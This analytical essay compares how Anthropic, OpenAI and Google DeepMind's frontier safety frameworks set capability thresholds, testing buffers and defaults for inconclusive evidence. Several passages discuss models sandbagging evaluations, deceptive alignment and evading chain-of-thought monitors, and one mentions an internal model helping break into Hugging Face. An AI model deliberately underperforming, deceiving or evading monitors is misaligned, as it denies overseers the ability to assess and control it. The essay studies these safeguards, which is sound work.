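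Anthropic has given its rivals' conduct more weight over time. In 2023 it accepted their conduct as an excuse only in an extreme emergency. In 2024 their conduct became a possible reason for lowering safeguards, and since 2026 a firm promise to delay has depended on knowing what rivals are doing.

### The revisions since

Version 3.1, of April 2026, settled the ambiguity in the AI research threshold. The later revisions moved some thresholds, and the change to the one for novel weapons is hard to classify as raising or lowering it. In version 3.0 that threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since version 3.3, of May, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of the few hundred or so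 leading specialists. Replacing an expert is a higher bar than giving significant help, but Anthropic also lowered the required level of damage to one comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. A model that helps a great deal without replacing an expert would probably have been more likely to qualify under the old text, while one that replaces the expert for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 qualifies only under the new text.

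Version 3.4 rewrote the AI research threshold again. Anthropic considers it met if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. Dramatic acceleration means progress at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If ordinary progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress multiplies it by 9 squared, or 81. Automation need only be a plausible cause of much of the doubling.

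The threshold depends on the overall rate of progress. Suppose that progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its usual pace, and that the tools brought it back to normal. They would have doubled the speed of research, but the field would be moving no faster than before, and Anthropic says it would not treat the threshold as crossed. It reasons that such a trend might continue and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. This probably loosens the threshold, since a model can contribute a great deal to research without meeting it, although the full-replacement condition spells out a second way to meet it. Anthropic remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

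Anthropic can also act when no trigger applies. In version 3.1 it added a sentence on pausing, in which it promised only to "strongly consider" a pause. That leaves the decision to the company, so it does not tighten the default. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

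## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: forecasts, indicative scores and expert judgement

In 2023 OpenAI chose to act on forecasts of what a model would soon be able to do. It has never adopted a general rule-out trigger like the one Anthropic followed from October 2024 to February 2026. Since April 2025 OpenAI has remained firmly committed to acting on forecasts only for the most dangerous capabilities. A committee decides the other cases by weighing test scores and other evidence.

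### The beta: four levels and two scores

OpenAI published the beta version of the framework on 18 December 2023. Staff rated a model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, which covered acting, spreading or doing AI research without human help. For CBRN weapons, a model rated low was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and one rated medium helped existing experts create a known threat. A model rated high helped anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a known threat, or enabled an expert to develop a novel one. A model rated critical could, for example, help anyone create a known threat, even without training. OpenAI called the levels speculative, and its sample scorecard mostly had an X where a test score would go.

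Staff rated each model twice in each area, before and after mitigation. For the first rating, they tested the "worst known case" of the model without safeguards, including versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. For the second, they repeated the same tests with safeguards in place.

| Rating before mitigation | Security against theft | Release | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | no extra requirement | allowed | allowed |
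| High | hardened | only if the rating after mitigation is medium or lower | allowed |
| Critical | hardened | only if the rating after mitigation is medium or lower | only if the rating after mitigation is high or lower |

The burden of proof lay with whoever wanted a higher rating until a model was rated high before mitigation. OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards worked before releasing the model. In one of OpenAI's sample scenarios, the Preparedness team, which runs the tests, submits a case with evidence that a new model has reached high risk in persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts it, and the restrictions take effect. OpenAI did not specify what would happen if the chair found a case only partly convincing.

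OpenAI promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. At the time, Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, or two doublings. On Anthropic's later estimate that effective compute grows about 35x a year, it would double roughly every ten weeks. But OpenAI set no safety buffer, so a model tested just short of the high level could have almost twice the effective compute of a model at that level by the next test. OpenAI relied on forecasting to guard against this.

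### Acting on a forecast

The restrictions applied to models that "reach (or are forecasted to reach)" high or critical risk before mitigation. A forecast alone could therefore oblige OpenAI to prepare before any test had shown that a model had reached either level.

Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of a set of dangerous tasks, then 20% after its effective compute doubles, and 30% after it doubles again. The latest score is below the threshold of 50%, but if the trend continues, the model will reach 50% after two more doublings, perhaps twenty weeks later. The developer fixes the size of a buffer in advance, whereas a forecast accounts for how fast the model is improving. A forecast fails if the model's ability jumps instead of following the trend.

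The beta did not specify how far ahead to look. Over a long enough horizon, a developer that keeps training larger models can forecast a crossing of almost any threshold, so the horizon largely determines how strict the trigger is. OpenAI gave one indication in a scenario about cyberattacks:

1. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting. Its updated estimates put a model now in training at critical cyber risk within six months.
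2. The team reports the forecast and asks the Safety Advisory Group to fast-track it.
3. The group and the chief executive accept the evidence, and the board does not overrule them.
4. OpenAI stops training the model until it has mitigations that will keep the risk at high or below. It also strengthens security against everyone who would now want to steal the model.
5. The team tests the model monthly, with and without mitigations. A third party audits the result, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, before training takes the model to the critical level.

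In this scenario, OpenAI halts training based on a forecast, before any model has crossed a threshold. That is considerably more cautious than waiting for a test to show a crossing. The actual rule was less strict. It required mitigations only "by the time we reach that risk level", which would have allowed training to continue for a while after the forecast.

The forecast trigger is still a rule-in trigger, because somebody has to establish that the model is on course to reach the threshold. The beta had no default for resolving disagreements, such as half the group expecting critical risk in six months and the other half in three years.

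The beta contained one rule-out requirement. To protect against critical risk, OpenAI needed "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned well enough not to start critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to. Inconclusive evidence would not meet this requirement. But the requirement covered only the model's inclinations, and it applied only after OpenAI had found or forecast critical capability through its ordinary process. OpenAI did not define "dependable" or specify what would happen without such evidence.

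### Version 2: from a score to a finding

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in its work, and kept High and Critical as capability thresholds. It also set out how to decide whether a model has crossed one:

1. Before release, staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, the preset score that signals a possible crossing.
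2. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, with any observations that affect how to read them.
3. The group considers the scores along with everything else it knows, such as how robust the test methods were. OpenAI calls this "holistic judgment".
4. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive might involve experts trying to draw out dangerous abilities, or a laboratory study.

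An indicative threshold works somewhat like a safety buffer, because it marks the point at which a model may have crossed a capability threshold. But a model that passes it gets closer scrutiny, not necessarily stronger safeguards. The framework gives no indicative scores, so outsiders cannot tell from it how wide the buffer is.

| Automated tests | Other evidence | What version 2 provides |
|---|---|---|
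| below the indicative threshold | no reason for doubt | the group may find no crossing |
| below the indicative threshold | doubts about the testing | the group may find no crossing or ask for a deep dive |
| above the indicative threshold | deep dive supports a crossing | the group can find a crossing, and safeguards follow |
| above the indicative threshold | deep dive leaves doubt | no rule |

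The group may find that a model has not crossed a capability threshold "if" the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds. On a strict reading, the group cannot clear a high-scoring model without more evidence, which would make the framework lean slightly towards rule-out. That reading is uncertain because OpenAI introduced the list of options with "can include" and allowed the group to weigh the quality of the tests.

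The invented model succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, where the threshold is 50%. If the indicative threshold is 6 tasks, the group asks for a deep dive. If 200 further trials confirm a rate of 40%, the group can reasonably find that the model has not crossed the threshold. If the deep dive is instead a panel of biologists who split evenly, version 2 has no clause that decides what applies. Under Anthropic's policy of the time, the same split would probably have meant ASL-3. At OpenAI, the chair of the group settles its recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. They may choose the stronger safeguards, but the framework does not require them to, nor does it require interim safeguards during a deep dive.

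The beta had no rule for this case either. Version 2 describes the procedure more fully and leaves the default where it was.

### Wording that leans towards rule-out

Several passages of version 2 suggest that OpenAI meant to be cautious about doubtful evidence. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. It also covers some changes to existing models, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. The "plausible chance" standard is a rule-out test for whether to examine a model, since OpenAI needs positive reasons to leave one out. These rules slightly tighten the coverage of releases, but a covered model gets stronger safeguards only if the Safety Advisory Group finds that it has crossed a threshold.

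OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It says that it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments but does not explain how. It also does not state how far below an indicative threshold a score must be to allow for the uncertainty.

The instruction on sandbagging is the closest version 2 comes to a rule-out trigger. If a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's response is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored if it had tried. One such bound would count every suspicious failure as a success. If a model succeeds on 3 of 20 tasks and testers find signs of deliberate failure on another 9, its raw score is 15% but its upper bound is 60%, which is over the 50% threshold in the invented example.

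However, OpenAI places sandbagging in its Research Categories, which are capabilities that it studies but that do not have High and Critical thresholds. It lists the upper bound under "potential response", which is a weak basis for calling it a commitment. The beta had nothing comparable, so the passage still tightens the framework a little, but it does not address the more ordinary problem of a model that scores low because its testers did a poor job.

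### Wording that leans the other way

Version 2 includes a presumption about models that OpenAI distils (trains on another model's outputs), fine-tunes or compresses from an earlier model. If the earlier model did not cross a High threshold, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This is rule-in reasoning, and it is sensible for compression, which rarely makes a model more capable. But fine-tuning can add a good deal of ability, and without testing the new model, staff may have no reason to suspect that it has.

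OpenAI also dropped the rule that it would test after every doubling of effective compute. Version 2 requires the automated tests before deployment. During development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) for assessment if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Whether a model is tested during training therefore now depends partly on a forecast, although good forecasts depend on recent tests. OpenAI remarked that reasoning techniques can now add capabilities without much extra training, which makes compute a less useful guide to when to test. But OpenAI could have kept this rule and added other occasions for testing, and the fixed interval guaranteed some evidence. The change clearly loosens the framework, most of all for models that OpenAI does not intend to release.

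Version 2 also loosened the requirements for elicitation. Under the beta, staff tested versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under version 2, they test a version that almost never refuses test questions, with the best available supporting software, and match their effort to the access that users will have. OpenAI's example is fine-tuning the model if it will release the weights. OpenAI may therefore skip fine-tuning for a model that customers can reach only through ChatGPT. But a thief who took the weights could fine-tune the model, and OpenAI's High security standard applies only to models that it has found to be High. Read literally, the framework lets OpenAI decide whether the weights need that protection without testing what a thief could do with them.

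### Forecasts after April 2025

The framework keeps the forecast trigger for Critical capability. Models that have reached Critical, "or are forecasted to reach" it, require additional safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. The wording no longer allows OpenAI to wait until a model reaches Critical. Once a model has reached it, the framework's table of thresholds also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The beta had allowed "safety-enhancing development" to continue.

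In those respects version 2 is somewhat tighter than the beta. It is vaguer about safeguards, because the beta required mitigations that would bring a forecast critical risk down to high, while version 2 requires only "additional" safeguards. When automated tests are inconclusive, suggesting only that a model "may possess or may be nearing" Critical capability, the group "retains discretion" over when to ask for a deep dive. Overall, the changes to the Critical trigger do little to tighten or loosen the default.

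For High, OpenAI replaced the forecast trigger with a commitment to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The beta had required OpenAI to have security in place by the time a forecast high model arrived, and to delay release until its mitigations were adequate. Under version 2, those duties depend on a formal finding. If the group thinks a model is 60% likely to be High but makes no such finding, OpenAI must have begun its safeguards, but the clause does not require it to finish them before release. This loosens the default for High models, though perhaps not by much in practice, since a company that has already built most of its safeguards has little reason not to use them.

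### Thresholds that moved

Version 2 also changed how capable a model must be to cross some thresholds. In the table below, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, weapons | enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training to create a known one | enables someone with basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat | higher |
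| Critical, cybersecurity | finds and develops zero-day exploits of all severities across all software projects | does so in many hardened, critical real-world systems | lower |
| Critical, AI research | does AI research fully autonomously, for example finding and confirming a twofold efficiency gain | is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | higher |

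The change to the cybersecurity threshold is a substantial tightening. Few models could ever qualify if they had to defeat "all software projects", whereas a model can plausibly defeat "many" hardened systems. (Both versions also allow a model to qualify by planning and carrying out novel attacks from start to finish.)

The research threshold has moved the other way, and part of it is slow to trigger. OpenAI calls the speed of progress a "lagging indicator". Its example is a generation taking four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace, and the faster pace must last "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have produced about three generations before the condition was met, or more than a year of progress at the old rate. The forecast trigger and the alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could both apply earlier.

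Some capabilities lost their thresholds. In the beta, a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" was high risk, and OpenAI could not release it without mitigation. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now handles persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Those measures may work well, but no level of persuasive ability triggers anything under the framework. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replication to the Research Categories, where it has listed possible responses but set no thresholds.

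### From a medium ceiling to "sufficiently minimize"

Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after mitigation was medium or lower. Version 2 replaces this ceiling with a requirement that OpenAI have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The old ceiling depended on repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model, which OpenAI now calls a "flawed approach". A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a biology test made up of them. But that shows only that it refuses when testers ask in that way, and someone determined to get an answer will try other ways. Version 2 requires staff to identify the plausible routes to harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether those safeguards work and how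 well they must work. Staff set out the evidence, the remaining risk and any notable limitations in a Safeguards Report.

The Safety Advisory Group again has three options. It can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more evaluation, or recommend changes if it finds the safeguards insufficient. It cannot recommend release while in doubt about the safeguards, but the framework states no consequence for doubt at the earlier stage, when the group decides whether a model is dangerous enough to need them. An inconclusive result at that stage can therefore keep a model from ever reaching the stricter review of safeguards.

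The move from the ceiling to the new standard is hard to classify as tightening or loosening. OpenAI must gather better evidence, and the word "confident" is demanding. But "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning, whereas "medium" had a written definition in each area. The chief executive or a delegate can also accept remaining risks that the group would not. The change does not affect the default for a model of uncertain capability, because the standard applies only after a finding.

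Version 2 drops the beta's demand for "dependable evidence" of alignment and instead lists five claims that OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm. At least one claim must cover each plausible known route to that harm. Two concern alignment itself, namely that the model reliably applies human values or that it reliably follows instructions. The others are that the model lacks the ability to act on its own, that oversight would catch it, and that the system around it would stop it. The claim that the model lacks the ability is a rule-out argument about capability, which OpenAI has to support with tests.

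OpenAI can therefore develop a Critical model without proving that it is aligned, if it can prove one of the other claims, which loosens the beta's single demand. But version 2 also requires safeguards against misalignment well before the Critical level, when OpenAI plans large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. This wider coverage probably matters more than the looser demand, and an outside reader, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought it much better than the beta's one sentence on alignment.

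### When a rival releases a dangerous model

The beta had no provision for lowering safeguards in response to competitors. Version 2 has a marginal-risk clause, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. If it only suspects that a rival's model is High, it must keep its safeguards in place. The adjustment applies only to the capability area concerned, and OpenAI must share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

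That last condition sets a minimum that drops when the rival's standards drop. If a competitor blocks no dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by blocking one in ten. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is also easier to meet when a rival has already made the dangerous capability available to everyone. The clause makes the framework less strict than the beta, though its conditions are more specific than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote.

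Rivals also affect the group's judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning what other companies have released and how well they have protected it. OpenAI did not apply the marginal-risk clause's conditions to this judgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's look sufficient without any public announcement that OpenAI had lowered them.

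By contrast, a rival cannot easily change the weapons threshold, because the baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021. A capable model released by another company in 2026 does not make OpenAI's own model less likely to count as High.

### The wording since version 2

In early December 2026, the second version of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was still current. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework's thresholds or its procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed them. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

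OpenAI has sometimes described particular models in language that the framework lacks. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on early test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. A rule-out trigger would have obliged OpenAI to act on that finding. Version 2 leaves the next step to the group's discretion when a model "may possess" Critical capability, so OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution.

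OpenAI has since written some narrower rules that put the burden of proof on itself. The monitoring system it described on 18 August alerts the safety, security and research teams to a suspected violation of a critical security boundary. If they "cannot conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a rule-out trigger with a deadline, but it applies to one event in one training run, not to a model's capability. In late September OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and feedback. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and it has not yet added the documentation requirement to its framework.

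OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, organises safeguards by the stage a model has reached: research, use inside the company, or release. According to a Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring models, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

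The review is closer to a rule-out default than anything in version 2, because a model does not advance until the evidence is good enough. It also covers earlier stages of development, whereas most of version 2's duties begin shortly before a release. The model that did most to break into Hugging Face in July, for example, was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. If OpenAI writes the review into its next framework, the default will be considerably stricter. For now, OpenAI has only described the review as company practice, and a model whose tests leave the group unsure whether it has reached a High threshold still falls under the April 2025 procedure.

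## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: alert thresholds below the critical level

In all four versions of Google DeepMind's framework, the trigger is a result that warns Google before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The warning obliges Google to examine the model more closely, but does not create a presumption that the model has reached the CCL. No version has a general rule for what happens if the closer examination is inconclusive. The closest thing to a rule-out trigger is in the passages on misalignment, which address the concern that an AI system might undermine human control.

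### Version 1.0: a warning with no room to spare

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, of May 2024, listed seven critical capability levels in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. To set a level, staff identified the main ways a model could cause harm and then the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. One biosecurity level, for example, was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats.

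Google planned to run "early warning evaluations" with a rule-in trigger set below the critical capability level (CCL) as a safety buffer. The trigger was a pass condition that "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". If a model passed, Google promised to "formulate a response plan based on the analysis of the CCL".

Google aimed to test its models at every 6x increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It wanted tests that it was "confident" a model would pass before coming within 6x effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress of the CCL. Google's testing interval was as large as its buffer. Anthropic's buffer at the time was also 6x, but it tested at every 4x, which left some room for error. Suppose models start to pass Google's tests at 1 unit of effective compute and the CCL lies at 6. A model that narrowly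 fails at 0.99 is next tested at 5.94, just before the CCL. If weak elicitation means that models pass only from 1.2, one that narrowly fails is next tested at about 7.1, after it has crossed the CCL.

Gains from training and fine-tuning can also accumulate between tests. Anthropic roughly estimates that three months of improvements after training are worth about 1.3x, so a model that nearly used up both the 6x and three-month allowances would have gained almost 8x. To be "confident", staff would have needed to make the tests considerably easier to pass than the 6x figure suggests. Google had not yet designed the tests, so nobody outside the company could check this.

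If a model reached an alert threshold before Google had suitable safeguards ready, Google would either "put on hold further deployment or development" or take extra steps, such as running more precise tests. Both options were meant "to ensure" that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security, and that Google did not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards. If the more precise tests left staff in doubt, they could hardly have ensured this without a hold. On a strict reading, then, the burden of proof passed to Google after a warning, much as it passed to Anthropic under its first policy, though Google never said so explicitly. Google did promise to "apply appropriate mitigations to models that reach evaluation thresholds", which tied safeguards to the warning itself. No later version of the framework includes such a direct commitment.

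However, Google had not decided what those safeguards would be. It described five levels of security and four levels of deployment safeguards without assigning any of them to a CCL, and it aimed to implement the framework by early 2025.

### Version 2.0: a duty to assess proximity

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) changed the pass condition to an "alert threshold". When a model reaches one, Google will "assess the proximity of the model to the CCL" and analyse the risk, with outside experts if necessary. The assessment informs a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards.

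The term "proximity" does not specify how near the model is to the CCL. If the model is "quite distant", the plan may involve no more than extra testing. If Google finds that readily available safeguards may not be enough, the plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The framework gives no guidance for cases in between. For example, if the invented model from earlier, which succeeds on 8 of 20 tasks, faces a CCL at 50% and an alert threshold at 6 tasks, staff must investigate. If the experts then disagree about whether the model has reached 50%, the framework leaves the response to whoever writes and approves the plan.

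Version 2.0 loosened the default. A hold had been one of two ways to meet a stated aim, and it became something a plan "may" include. Google also replaced the testing schedule with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". It kept a safety buffer but no longer gave its size. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer inadequate, but outsiders cannot tell how early the alert is meant to come.

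Version 2.0 is stricter than its predecessor once a model has reached a CCL. Google recommended a security level for each misuse CCL on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. It chose level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for the two thresholds on AI research. A model at any of these CCLs also needed a safety case, which a company body had to find adequate before general release. In version 1.0, Google had left open which CCLs would need one. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council had to approve the response plan.

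Under the revised framework, staff who want to release a model at a Critical Capability Level (CCL) must show that its safeguards are good enough, but nobody has to show that a model is below the CCL. The safety case therefore does not help when it is unclear whether a model has reached the CCL.

Google also weakened its commitment to the framework as a whole, writing that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 had no such condition, and the new condition is vaguer than the footnote about competitors in Anthropic's policy at the time.

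Google also extended its weapons level to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. But the new level covered only help for a "low-resourced actor", and Google dropped the level for a model that helps experts develop novel biological threats. It also removed the autonomy level, on the grounds that its new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk.

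### The clause on deceptive alignment

Google defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, and set two levels of "instrumental reasoning" for it. A model reaches the first when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The safeguard at this level, for high-stakes uses, is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model reaches the second level when its reasoning is too advanced for the monitor, so that Google cannot detect or rule out the danger even while watching the model's outputs.

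Google expected to rely on two arguments. The first is that the model is below the first critical capability level (CCL) and so could not substantially undermine human control. The second is that the monitor would catch malicious behaviour, as confirmed by a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold. If neither argument works, "a model is deemed to have reached the second CCL". This is a rule-out trigger, and it is the only place in the four versions where Google expressly treats a model as having reached a level because it could not show otherwise.

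It tightened the framework, because version 1.0 had mentioned misaligned AI only as a topic for future work. But the practical effect was small. Google presented the two arguments as an approach it expected to take, "looking forward", and that developers "should" take. The second level had no safeguard attached, only a note that research was under way. A model for which neither argument held would therefore have reached a level at which the framework required no specific action.

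Arguments that a model lacks an ability are also hard to get right. Google DeepMind has published a safety case that its models are incapable of scheming, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reviewed it using Assurance 2.0, a framework for assessing such arguments, and found substantive new concerns that materially affected its scope. The paper warned that developers who write their own safety cases are prone to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. A rule-out trigger is therefore weaker if the company alone decides whether it has ruled out the danger.

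### Version 3.0: written acceptance criteria

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) keeps the alert sentence from version 2.0 word for word. It removes the sentence about putting deployment or development on hold and the requirement that named councils approve the response plan. This loosens the framework only slightly, because the hold had been optional.

Google now described its risk assessment in three steps:

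1. Identification. Staff choose the areas where severe harm seems most likely and write specific scenarios for each.
2. Analysis. They run the early warning evaluations and compare the results with the alert thresholds. They may also draw on outside tests and on monitoring of models already in use.
3. Determination. They decide whether the model "has met or will meet a CCL" and, if so, whether it needs further safeguards.

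Version 3.0 introduced the rule that Google must assess a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions after a material gain. For models that Google releases, this is stricter than the earlier "regularly". But for a model that spends a long time in training or is only used inside the company, the framework no longer guarantees tests at fixed intervals, as the 2024 schedule would have done.

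Google also wrote down its criteria for accepting risk. If the assessment "indicates no CCL is reached", Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If it indicates that the model has reached a misuse CCL, the risk is acceptable if Google judges that the safeguards and security are adequate. An inconclusive assessment meets neither criterion. This could mean that Google needs a positive finding that the model is below every CCL before it can go ahead, which would be a rule-out trigger. It could also mean that the model needs no extra safeguards unless Google finds that it has reached a CCL. The text does not specify which, so the default for inconclusive evidence is as unclear as it was in version 2.0.

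If staff investigate a flagged model and conclude that it falls short of the CCL, the first criterion applies as if there had been no alert. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It says its tests must be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, but it does not specify a margin. It exempts AI research from this concern because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research.

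For models that had reached a CCL, version 2.0 required a safety case before general release, and version 3.0 required one before any external deployment. For AI research CCLs, version 3.0 also required one before large-scale use inside Google. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that this is because such use can itself pose risks.

Google dropped the sentence making its adoption of the protocols depend on the rest of the field, but its safety case may now take into account that another company's model has reached the same CCL with weaker safeguards, in which case Google's release is "less likely to materially increase risk". The clause that lets Google match other developers' weaker security also first appeared in this version. Google introduced its list of acceptable conditions with "for example", which leaves room for others.

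### Whether the sharper definitions raise the bar

According to Flynn and colleagues, Google "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The table compares the old and new thresholds.

| Area | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | significantly helps a low-resourced actor, substantially increasing the ability to cause a mass casualty event | helps low- to medium-resourced actors enough to add expected harm at severe scale | unclear |
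| Attacks on poorly defended organisations | drastically cuts the cost of a complete cyberattack | no threshold | removed |
| High-impact cyberattacks | cuts the cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more | helps enough to add expected harm at severe scale | unclear |
| Speeding up AI research | can accelerate, or has accelerated, AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate | has accelerated AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | higher |
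| Automating AI research | automates the whole process at a competitive cost | automates the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost | probably lower |
| Manipulation | no threshold | can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | new |

The definitions that refer to expected harm are the hardest to compare, because expected harm depends on more than the model. Suppose that 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The added expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. If only five groups try, it is 50. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but staff might find that it has reached the CCL only in the first. Because risk estimates are so unreliable,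 including one in the threshold probably leaves more cases in doubt, and version 3.0 has no rule for deciding them.

Version 3.0 made the threshold for speeding up AI research harder to reach by requiring that the acceleration has already happened. Under version 2.0, a model qualified if it "can" accelerate progress, so a forecast from its abilities would have been enough. Google partly offset this change by allowing itself to set the alert threshold using information about its own progress, so the alert may come earlier.

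Google had also described its earlier CCLs as "conservative" because it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. Version 3.0 omits that remark. A conservative CCL provides a buffer because a model reaches it before becoming dangerous. If the CCL moves closer to the point of danger, only the alert threshold provides a buffer, and that threshold moves up with the CCL.

Raising a threshold can also turn an inconclusive result into a rule-out. The invented model's interval of about 22% to 61% is inconclusive for a threshold of 50%. If the developer raises the threshold to 70%, the same score rules out a crossing, even though the model and the tests have not changed.

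The narrower definitions probably raised the thresholds overall, which loosened the framework for models near the old ones. The clearest loss is the threshold for low-effort attacks on poorly defended organisations. Automation is the most likely exception, if "any team" means that automating one team is enough. It could also mean every team, which would put that threshold close to where it was.

The manipulation level tightens the framework by covering a new area. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google calls its level "exploratory" and expects it may change substantially.

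On misalignment, however, version 3.0 loosened the default. Google kept the two instrumental reasoning levels but called the section "illustrative only" and attached no acceptance criteria to it. It removed the clause that deemed a model to have reached the second level, along with the two arguments that could have kept a model below it. The monitor had been a safeguard to use in high-stakes deployments, but became one that Google "may" apply in internal ones. But the new reviews of AI research CCLs also had to consider misalignment.

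### Version 3.1: tracked levels below the critical ones

Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) in April, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

The sentence on alerts is again unchanged, but a new glossary clarifies it. Google puts a response plan in place "to prepare for future models reaching a CCL". An alert is therefore mainly a warning about the flagged model's successors, and the wording seems to imply that the flagged model itself has not yet reached a CCL. The glossary places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, whereas version 1.0 had a 6x buffer.

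Google may now also respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. This makes sense when a test was too easy to pass. But unlike Anthropic's first policy, Google's framework does not require a pause in training or the board's approval before the update, so this new option slightly loosens the trigger.

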